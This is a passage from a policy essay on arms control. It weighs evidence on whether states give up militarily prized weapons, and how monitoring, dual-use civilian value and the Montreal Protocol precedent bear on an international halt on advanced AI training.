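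Supporters of early rules answer that even a flawed one gives later negotiators something to build on, and bullets are their best example. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets did not cover the expanding "dum-dum" bullets that Britain began making in India in the 1890s. Britain valued these highly for colonial wars and argued in 1899 that they were lawful because they did not explode. Other governments extended the principle behind the 1868 ban to them anyway, some of them glad to take a useful weapon from Britain, and Britain accepted the new ban in 1907. Bombing is a much weaker example. States did not agree on a binding set of rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, long after bombing had destroyed dozens of cities. If an early failure counts as groundwork whenever a treaty follows, however late, no case could show that an early rule was useless.

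Better drafting might solve part of the problem. Scharre and Lamberth advise that early rules should describe what a weapon is intended to do, as the laser protocol does, and avoid technical details that will change. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, distinguishes two kinds of imprecise rule. A vague rule has unclear limits, so each government can read it as it likes. A general rule covers a broad category, such as all poisonous gases, and so plainly includes any new gas. He tested this by commissioning 450 national security lawyers to advise on a hypothetical technology, varying how novel the technology was, how precise the treaty was, and whether the client government wanted permission to go ahead. General wording drew the lawyers towards the same, more restrictive reading, even when the client wanted a permissive one.

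His historical comparison supports the same conclusion. The Geneva Protocol on gas is about 350 words long and survived decades of new chemistry without amendment, whereas the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a text of more than 200 pages, had to amend it to deal with the Russian nerve agents called novichoks. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the convention's general ban already covered any toxic chemical used as a weapon, and the parties amended only the list of chemicals that states must declare. Even if broad wording stops a government from claiming that its new weapon is legal, the government may still want the weapon. A broader rule also requires states to give up more things whose value they do not know.

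Waiting to learn a weapon's value can make a ban harder to verify, and better drafting cannot remove that problem. The tests that would have shown Washington and Moscow what MIRVs were worth also made a ban on them very hard to check from a distance.

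## How far the record supports a general rule

The INF Treaty and South Korea's abandoned bomb programme each come close to disproving the strong form of the military-value claim. The weak form is about how often states give up weapons of high and low value, so testing it requires a fair sample of weapons. The famous cases are not a fair sample, because people mostly remember the agreements that lasted or collapsed badly.

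### Forty-four attempts in one table

Scharre and Lamberth end their study with a table of past attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The table has 44 rows, with columns for the era, the weapon, the year, the rule or treaty, whether it was legally binding, the type of regulation, whether it succeeded, and the motivation.

They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used, and they qualify many of their verdicts because few agreements hold perfectly. They call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", although one of those exceptions was the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history.

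The table has no column for military value. The motivation column gives reasons for restraint, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering or preventing an arms race, but nothing in the table shows how much armies wanted the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth discuss value in their text and conclude that it matters most, but a reader cannot check that conclusion against the table.

The totals below group the rows by type of restraint. "Held" includes general success with some exceptions. The next column covers mixed results and agreements that worked for a time and then collapsed.

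| Type of restraint | Held | Held in part or for a time | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using a weapon | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules on how to use a weapon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ban on making or having a weapon | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban on putting weapons in some place | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on numbers, ownership, deployment or tests | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit on the spread of weapons | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
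| Unwritten restraint | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 (61 per cent) held. That rate overstates the odds for a new proposal, because every row but one is about a rule that somebody adopted. The exception is the row for attempts to ban submarines in 1899 and 1922. The Baruch Plan and the effort to ban MIRVs have no rows. Both concerned weapons that powerful states prized, so leaving them out makes prized weapons look easier to restrain than they were.

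The rows also differ in how much they cover. Poison and gas take up at least six, while the five strategic arms agreements from SALT I to New START share one.

The counts may still offer some evidence that clear rules hold better. None of the three attempts to regulate how armies use a weapon fully held, compared with eight of the 13 bans on use whose outcome is known. If the type of rule made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. But the table treats the 1907 rule on bombing undefended towns as a ban on use, although it left other bombing legal. Counting it as a regulation instead changes the comparison to none of four against eight of 12, a gap that would occur by chance one time in 26. Because the result depends so much on how one rule is classified, it is only a hint.

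### Why a list of successes can mislead

Suppose there have been 100 types of weapon, 80 of low military value and 20 that armies prized, and that states restrained 10 per cent of each group. Value has no effect on restraint in this example, yet eight of the ten successes involve low-value weapons. Somebody who studied only the successes might conclude that low value makes restraint more likely, because they would not see that the failures, 72 low-value weapons and 18 prized ones, have the same mix.

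If value does matter, and states restrain only one of the 20 prized weapons, then low-value weapons account for eight of the nine successes, or 89 per cent. The list of successes looks almost the same as before, although a prized weapon is now only half as likely to be restrained as a low-value one. One can see that difference only by counting the failures too.

A test of the rule also has to count the weapons that nobody tried to restrain, such as the machine gun, which no conference made a serious attempt to ban and which therefore appears in no table of attempts. Suppose there are 100 weapons, 80 of low military value and 20 of high value. Governments try to restrain 16 of the low-value weapons and succeed with eight. They try to restrain only two of the high-value weapons, because they expect to fail, and succeed with one. Half of the attempts succeed in each group, so a table of attempts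 shows no effect of value, even though governments have restrained 10 per cent of all the low-value weapons and only 5 per cent of the high-value ones.

Leaving weapons out can also bias the result the other way. Armies quietly drop many low-value weapons without a treaty. A researcher who counts each of these as a failure to agree will make such weapons look harder to restrain than they are.

### Anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs

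Cases of unwritten restraint are even harder to count, because no document records them. Scharre and Lamberth overstate both of their Cold War examples when they say that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon, a spacecraft that approached its target in orbit and exploded, about 20 times between 1968 and 1982. In 1983 Moscow announced that it would not be the first to put such weapons in space. The United States had nuclear-armed anti-satellite rockets on a Pacific island in the 1960s, and in 1985 it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from a fighter aircraft. Congress then barred further tests against satellites as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing, and the air force dropped the programme in 1988. Both sides relied on satellites to warn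 them of a missile attack, so each had a reason to prefer that neither have the weapon. But the American programme was also expensive and behind schedule, so mutual restraint is only part of the explanation.

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that kills mainly by radiation. NATO wanted it to stop Soviet tank crews in West Germany without flattening the towns around them. President Carter put off production in 1978 after protests in Europe. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, and the United States built several hundred warheads but kept them at home. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev said his country had tested such a weapon but had not put it into production. The Soviet army had far more tanks than NATO and less need for a weapon against enemy tanks, so Moscow may not have wanted the weapon anyway.

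Scharre and Lamberth's table describes both cases more carefully, as norms against deployment. Even so, two rivals may have left a weapon undeployed out of restraint, or because one of them lacked interest or money. It is hard to know which without their internal papers.

### Judging value by the outcome

A researcher who counts every weapon can still rate their value wrongly. Take the 100 weapons again, and suppose value makes no difference to restraint, so that states have restrained eight of the 80 low-value weapons and two of the 20 prized ones. A historian then decides that those two can't have been worth much, since states gave them up, and moves them to the low-value group. That group now has ten successes out of 82, and the prized group has none out of 18. The strong form of the claim appears to hold without exception, even though value and restraint were unrelated in the original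 data.

This can easily happen without bad faith, because officials who have agreed to give up a weapon have a reason to play down its value. The Pentagon had such a reason in 1995 when it said it had no requirement for blinding, and governments leaving the Mine Ban Convention in 2025 had a reason to play up the value of mines. Among ratings that predate a decision, war plans are more trustworthy than budget requests, since armed forces tend to exaggerate when they ask for money.

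### Treaties that require little change

A treaty can also count as a success because it required almost nothing. In the early 1990s some scholars argued that states nearly always comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She compares 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, with 15 in a district that made no cuts. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

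States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so the researchers estimate it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend before it.

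A hypothetical tariff agreement shows why the size of the cuts matters. Two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree on equal cuts, and each is tempted to cheat while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. A threat to retaliate for two periods is enough to hold both countries to a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Good compliance with small cuts therefore does not show that states would comply with large ones.

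By this measure the early strategic arms agreements were shallow. SALT I froze American land-based launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II would have let each side's land-based missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40 per cent by 1985. The INF Treaty, START I and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe went much deeper, and START I cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent. Downs and colleagues suspect that even these were less deep than they look, because they are measured against a Soviet Union that no longer existed. They liken this to judging NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. That is a fair point about START I, but the INF Treaty was signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

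They also expect more cheating on deep treaties, and cite the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement and the one with the most violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for instance, was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Another of their examples, the battleship *Yamato*, was not a violation, because Japan began building it after the treaty had lapsed.

A ban on a low-value weapon is shallow almost by definition, because a state that does not want a weapon would not have built many anyway. Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on weapons in Antarctica, on the moon and on the seabed as successful, but no state was close to putting weapons in any of these places. Such bans are good evidence of what states will sign, which is all the military-value claim strictly requires, but poor evidence that a treaty can change what states do. Shallow agreements on prized weapons raise the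 same problem, since a cap set at the level both sides already planned is easy to keep.

### Coe and Vaynman on transparency and security

Even a perfect sample could show that military value and restraint are correlated without showing that value is the cause. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, because inspections that reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Stalin had reason to fear such exposure in 1946.

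In the model, the state that might arm in secret decides whether to admit inspectors. The other state may miss an attempt to arm, but it never gets a false alarm. It can offer concessions in return for restraint and respond to cheating by arming or going to war.

An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack. Suppose deterring cheating takes at least a 40 per cent chance of detection in each period. If inspections reveal enough to make attacking preferable only when that chance exceeds 60 per cent, any level from 40 to 60 per cent works. If the limit is 30 per cent, no level works, and the two states arm even though both would prefer a deal. If spies and satellites alone provide a 40 per cent chance of detection, the states can agree without inspectors.

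Coe and Vaynman test this in three settings. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it still had weapons. Drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein blocked them to protect himself. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy American officials would have made him easier to overthrow.

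Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that no inspection of ship numbers was needed, "since there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Limits on aircraft were harder to verify, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain did not want them to see how low its own stocks of war material had fallen. It had promised to help defend France, and feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned of the shortage.

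For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman compare talks that failed with later talks on similar weapons that succeeded. A 1964 American proposal to freeze strategic missiles failed, but by 1972 satellites had made monitoring good enough for SALT I. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled in 1983. They succeeded after American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed inspecting a single missile plant, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing its design. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

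The battleships are the best evidence for the theory. Admirals valued battleships above every other weapon, yet governments capped them and did not limit weapons the admirals valued less, which military value cannot explain. The Cold War comparisons are less clear because other conditions changed between the cases. By 1972 the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers, so it had less to lose from a freeze than in 1964. Between the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the American missiles arrived in Europe and Gorbachev came to power.

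Coe and Vaynman chose the settings for their variety, not at random. The arms races in these settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Problems with monitoring did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since other obstacles may have been enough to prevent agreement in some of these cases.

Coe and Vaynman's theory is also compatible with the military-value claim. The proofs in their online appendix assume that the state would arm without a deal, which excludes states that value the weapon too little to bother. Low value may therefore explain why states give up some weapons so readily, while the difficulty of monitoring helps explain which weapons they can agree to restrain among those they want.

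### Few parties and clear lines

Scharre and Lamberth think agreements are easier when few states have to take part. They point out that the American and Soviet treaties worked for years despite complicated rules, and that these treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime, unlike the wartime rules for submarines.

The number of parties to an agreement is hard to separate from the weapon's value. Long-range missiles are highly valued and too difficult for most countries to build, so talks about them involve few parties. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recommend treaties with many members where most states give up little by complying, and talks between two rivals where interests clash. If diplomats already work this way, large treaties will mostly cover weapons of low value, and comparing them with small treaties would mix up the effect of value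 with the effect of the number of parties.

The effect of a clear rule is similarly hard to separate from the effect of low military value. Negotiators can usually write a simple ban when nobody wants the weapon, but when armies value some uses of it, they demand exemptions that complicate the rule. If the rule then fails, the cause may be its complexity, or it may be that the states that asked for the exemptions always wanted the weapon. The ban on gas helps separate these explanations because it was simple even though armies saw some value in gas, but it is only one case.

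### Political relations and Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control depends on political relations, so enemies cannot get the agreements they need, and states that get on well have little need for the agreements they could reach. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies this argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He writes that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France and cannot get a useful one from Russia or China, because those two want to overturn the international order it defends.

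Dodge (2026) makes a similar argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, drawing on a century of American experience, starting with the naval treaties. She thinks negotiating does not by itself improve relations, and that America's rivals arm for their own purposes whatever the United States does. In the foreword, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the institute that published her study, describes a "near consistent record of failure".

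That is hard to reconcile with a table in which 25 of 41 attempts held. Part of the difference is that Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states showed restraint, while Dodge and Payne ask whether an agreement left the United States safer. The 1972 limits on missile defence can pass the first test and fail the second. Dodge also uses her cases to illustrate five fallacies, so they are no more representative than a list of successes would be.

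Egel and Vaynman reply that states have reached agreements in both good times and bad. They count SALT I and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 as products of calmer periods, and the INF Treaty as one negotiated amid tension. The INF Treaty is a debatable example, because the talks began at a very tense time but succeeded only after relations had started to improve under Gorbachev. Gray's followers could cite it as support for their own view. But if they treat every agreement as proof that relations were already good, their argument becomes as circular as the one about value.

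Britain and Germany's restraint over gas in the Second World War is a better counterexample, though nobody negotiated it during the war. Gray's argument is more convincing about treaties that need new talks and inspectors than about habits of restraint that both sides can maintain without them.

Political relations also affect how much a weapon is worth. If a study of the warhead cuts after the Cold War ignored the improvement in relations, it would attribute all the cuts to low military value. Accounting for it might lead the study to underestimate the role of military value, since better relations presumably lead to cuts partly by making weapons less useful.

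### The attempt to measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Statisticians have tried hardest with the NPT to separate a treaty's effect from the effect of which countries chose to join. No country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. But many members never wanted the bomb, so this record is weaker evidence for the treaty than it seems.

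A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the data cannot easily show whether the treaty reduced proliferation. Some countries joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and then found it too risky to cheat. In a third group, a new government regretted the promise it had inherited. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but every member has a reason to say it never wanted the bomb. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

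Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year from its known characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had been similarly likely to ratify. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

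Matching can account only for measured differences. Governments that want the bomb hide their intentions, so two countries that look alike in the data may have had quite different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to reverse their result, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. CSIS calls their answer the most credible statistical one so far but warns that the question may have no definite answer.

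The study is good evidence that a treaty can restrain some states that might otherwise have wanted a prized weapon. Because it compares countries facing the same weapon, it provides little evidence on whether states give up low-value weapons more often than prized ones. Testing that would require matching weapons, and there are far fewer types of weapon than countries observed over several decades.

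### What a fair test would record in advance

A fair test would begin with a list of weapons compiled without regard to treaties. It could use military handbooks from each period to list every type that a major army fielded or tested after 1868, including the weapons nobody tried to restrain.

Researchers would then rate each weapon's value from documents written before any talks began, with separate ratings for sole-possession, mutual-possession and marginal value. The raters should not know what later happened to the weapon. That would be nearly impossible to ensure for poison gas, but feasible for obscure weapons or if someone removed the names from the documents.

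Researchers would also have to define success beforehand. They should count renunciation separately from limitation, and restraint in peacetime separately from restraint in war. Judging each agreement over a fixed period, say 20 years from signature, would keep them from calling the naval treaties a success in 1930 and a failure in 1940. They would also need to estimate each agreement's depth from the parties' procurement plans just before signing. To compare military value with other explanations, they would record how many states had to agree, how simple the rule was, how well each side could monitor the other without inspectors, and how hostile relations were when talks began.

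Such a test might still be inconclusive because there are so few prized weapons. If states restrain 10 per cent of all weapons and value makes no difference, there is a 12 per cent chance that they will restrain none of 20 prized ones, so even a complete lack of restraint could be due to chance. It would take 29 prized weapons, all unrestrained, to bring that probability below 5 per cent. In practice, more would be needed because the cases are not independent. The same few governments made most of the decisions, often at the same conferences.

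## Civilian economic value as a second obstacle

A landmine has no civilian use, so banning it costs an economy next to nothing. Most technology that armies want is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and this makes restraint harder. A ban that covers the civilian uses deprives a country of the income they would have produced, while one that exempts them lets a government hide military work in a civilian factory. Either problem can prevent an agreement even when the technology has only modest military value.

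In the two-state game, let b be the yearly civilian gain that an agreement makes a state forgo. It enters the condition for restraint in the same way as V, the gain against outsiders that helped to undo the INF Treaty:

d^k ≥ (A + b)/(A + C)

Suppose a technology has an A of only 0.5, C is 1 and k is 1. If b is zero, a d of 0.33 is enough to sustain restraint. If b is 0.8, d has to be at least 0.87. Once b reaches 1, no agreement is possible, because each state is at least as well off when both have the technology as when neither does. (This assumes that a cheat collects the civilian gain from the first day. A cheat that has to hide its products gains less at first, but the bargain still disappears when b reaches C.)

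An exemption for civilian uses lowers b but may lengthen k, the time a cheat has before its rival responds. If the exemption preserves three-quarters of the civilian gain, b falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the required d falls from 0.87 to 0.47. But if it also lets the cheat pass off its violation as civilian activity for four periods instead of one, the required d rises back to 0.83.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

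Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe had argued that inspections fail when they expose too much. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) later examined which technologies make that problem worst, sorting them by two features. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Besides appearance, distinguishability depends on whether the two versions share a production process, where armed forces deploy theirs, and how fast a civilian product can become a weapon.

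Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector at a drone factory might learn about many other drones, including commercial ones whose designs a competitor would like to copy, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Low distinguishability between military and civilian uses means a treaty needs more inspection, and high integration makes that inspection more dangerous to the country that allows it.

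| Military and civilian uses | Range of uses | Prediction | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Few obstacles to agreement | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreement possible with few or restricted inspections | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
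| Hard to tell apart | Wide | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970 |

The 29 cases cover 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Rockets, for example, became easier to control. When the United States proposed a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964, it could already see the main Soviet space launch sites by satellite, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites, while the missiles sat in underground silos. The two governments then agreed to SALT I without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for this, but Vaynman and Volpe think the change in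 the rockets was a separate reason.

Anti-satellite weapons became harder to restrict from the 1970s, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American space shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same governments signed agreements on missiles in those years.

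The evidence fits the theory well, but perhaps too easily. Vaynman and Volpe themselves graded the technologies, and although they used a codebook, they knew which talks had succeeded. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the dead zone because nobody could verify compliance, even though the theory predicts no treaty there. Washington's lack of interest in the weapons explains that treaty more simply. If so, states can agree to a treaty on weapons of low military value even in the dead zone, though Moscow's cheating shows that such a treaty may restrain them little.

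### How treaties kept civilian uses legal

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves nearly all of the chemical industry alone. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

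Inspectors work from three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and the first has the strictest rules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and which factories now use in bulk to make plastics.

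American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, their main association had backed it for more than a decade, and its 193 members held over 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators in 1997 that the industry had helped write the inspection rules, tested them repeatedly and worked hard to protect trade secrets, as the federation's *Industry, business support CWC* reports.

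The companies also stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out of the convention, because members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Webber gave the same estimate in a letter that put the industry's exports at $60 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*. A loss of $600 million would have been 1 per cent of those exports, so the threat to trade probably mattered less than the convention's leaving most of the companies' business legal.

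Opponents thought the convention was too generous to civilian chemistry. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* objected that the treaty's promise of cooperation on peaceful chemistry might spread weapons. It said the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s had done the same with nuclear technology.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test of purpose and quantity but no inspectors to apply it, so Biopreparat could pass as a pharmaceutical company. The NPT's right to nuclear energy extends to plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, as long as inspectors can account for the material. The accounts have to be accurate because about eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb.

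Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries accepted such close inspection because nuclear technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces. They also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

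### What the same exemptions would need for AI

To copy the chemical schedules, governments would need a list of AI systems with few civilian uses. They could probably list some, such as software trained to guide a particular missile, but the same general-purpose model can write code for a bank or for a weapons laboratory. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", which is too strong a claim for narrow rules on use. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This places no burden on civilian companies, although neither country can check that the other complies.

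A test of purpose and quantity would be hard to apply to AI because a company can present almost any large model as a commercial product, whereas a vaccine company cannot explain why it needs a tonne of anthrax. The AI company can also copy a trained model for an army at almost no cost.

The NPT's method of accounting for a scarce material looks more promising. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of these chips. But a data centre also holds the private data of banks, hospitals and government departments. Inspectors would need to measure how much computing went into training a model without seeing the model or the customers' data. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but no arms control agreement has relied on them.

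Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses their theory to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But the theory has not been tested on anything quite like AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they expect AI to matter mainly as an enabling technology of this kind.

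They also address limits on military AI, whereas a halt would stop all training beyond some threshold. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a system's training exceeded the threshold, not whether the system was meant for a bank or an army. This would make cheating easier to define, but it would also give up the civilian gains, so b is higher. Governments can usually reduce one of these problems only by making the other worse.

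As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do with AI, since others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting software. They concede that a response would come only after the damage. That delay may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a power station, but not if the first failure of a very capable system could be irreversible.

### The money at stake

Early in 2026 Amazon told investors that it planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together the three companies planned to spend roughly $500 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Most of the money is for data centres and chips, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

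Revenue is smaller and harder to measure. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion in 2024. An annualised figure is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can be far from the full year's revenue if a company is growing or shrinking fast. Press reports in 2026 have given much higher figures, often from unnamed sources. Adding up the revenue of different companies would also count some money twice, because AI developers pay much of what they earn to cloud companies, which spend it on chips.

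A halt on training would preserve some of this value. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and many of the new data centres would run them. But the companies would lose the extra revenue they expect from better systems, and much of the planned spending makes sense only if they earn that revenue.

Both leading governments also link AI to economic growth. An American executive order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain the country's dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to make AI an important source of growth by 2030. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit would expect unrestricted AI to bring a large and lasting rise in growth rates. He also expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limit, regardless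 of its purpose.

### How the Montreal Protocol ended the trade in CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best evidence that governments can close down a valuable civilian industry. These chemicals were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and were worth about a billion dollars a year. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 its members agreed in London to phase them out by 2000.

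The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but began supporting international limits in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont had a commercial reason. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. After American consumers turned against aerosols, factories had too much capacity, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

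DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were available, so the new market depended on governments restricting them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the price. The treaty thus restrained an industry that was past its peak and gave its largest companies a more profitable product to sell.

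DuPont had already identified HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived the research in 1986, the year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Falkner argues that the speed at which companies found replacements largely set the pace of later cuts. Without waiting for DuPont's substitutes, electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

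Trade rules kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Under Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it met the same limits. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries helped them switch.

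Some producers still cheated. Scientists found that emissions of one CFC were rising although official production had been zero for years, and they traced the gas to eastern Asia. They could detect the violation without inspecting factories because the gas was in the air. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how Chinese authorities closed a factory after its owner admitted to investigators that he had broken the rules.

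### Whether AI has anything similar

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to agreement among scientists, available alternatives and help for countries that would otherwise have lost out. It warns that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisation and brings more immediate competitive gains.

Alternatives are the hardest of these to reproduce. A refrigerator that uses HFC-134a keeps food just as cold as one that uses CFCs, but an AI system below a limit cannot do what buyers wanted from the system above it. The closest equivalent to a substitute would be an advanced system that its makers could prove safe. Finke discusses research towards one, but notes that many AI developers treat the goal as intractable. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they would favour a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement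 was feasible. Unlike DuPont, neither company had a more profitable product that it could sell only if the existing one were banned.

Maxwell and Briscoe explain that the ozone treaty gave large benefits to a few producers and spread its costs over many users. They expected climate policy to be harder because its costs would fall on a few industries while everyone shared the benefits. An AI halt would probably resemble climate policy in this respect, since a few rich companies would lose the most.

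AI has a possible equivalent to the trade rules. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A group of countries that included the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply any country that stayed outside an agreement. That would put heavy pressure on most countries but less on China, which is building its own chip industry, partly because the United States already restricts what it can buy.

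Finke borrows the two-stage structure of the ozone treaties. In 1985 the Vienna Convention committed its members to research, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limit at the start and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. Governments would therefore have to accept the economic loss before anyone had found a substitute, whereas DuPont had identified a substitute for CFCs eleven years before the Montreal Protocol.

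## What the record predicts for a halt on prized AI capabilities

A halt on training AI systems beyond some threshold would deny armed forces several capabilities at once, some of which they want more than others. A general may prize software that identifies targets but have no use for software that helps someone grow anthrax. The military-value claim therefore leads to a different prediction for each capability, depending on its sole-possession, mutual-possession and marginal value.

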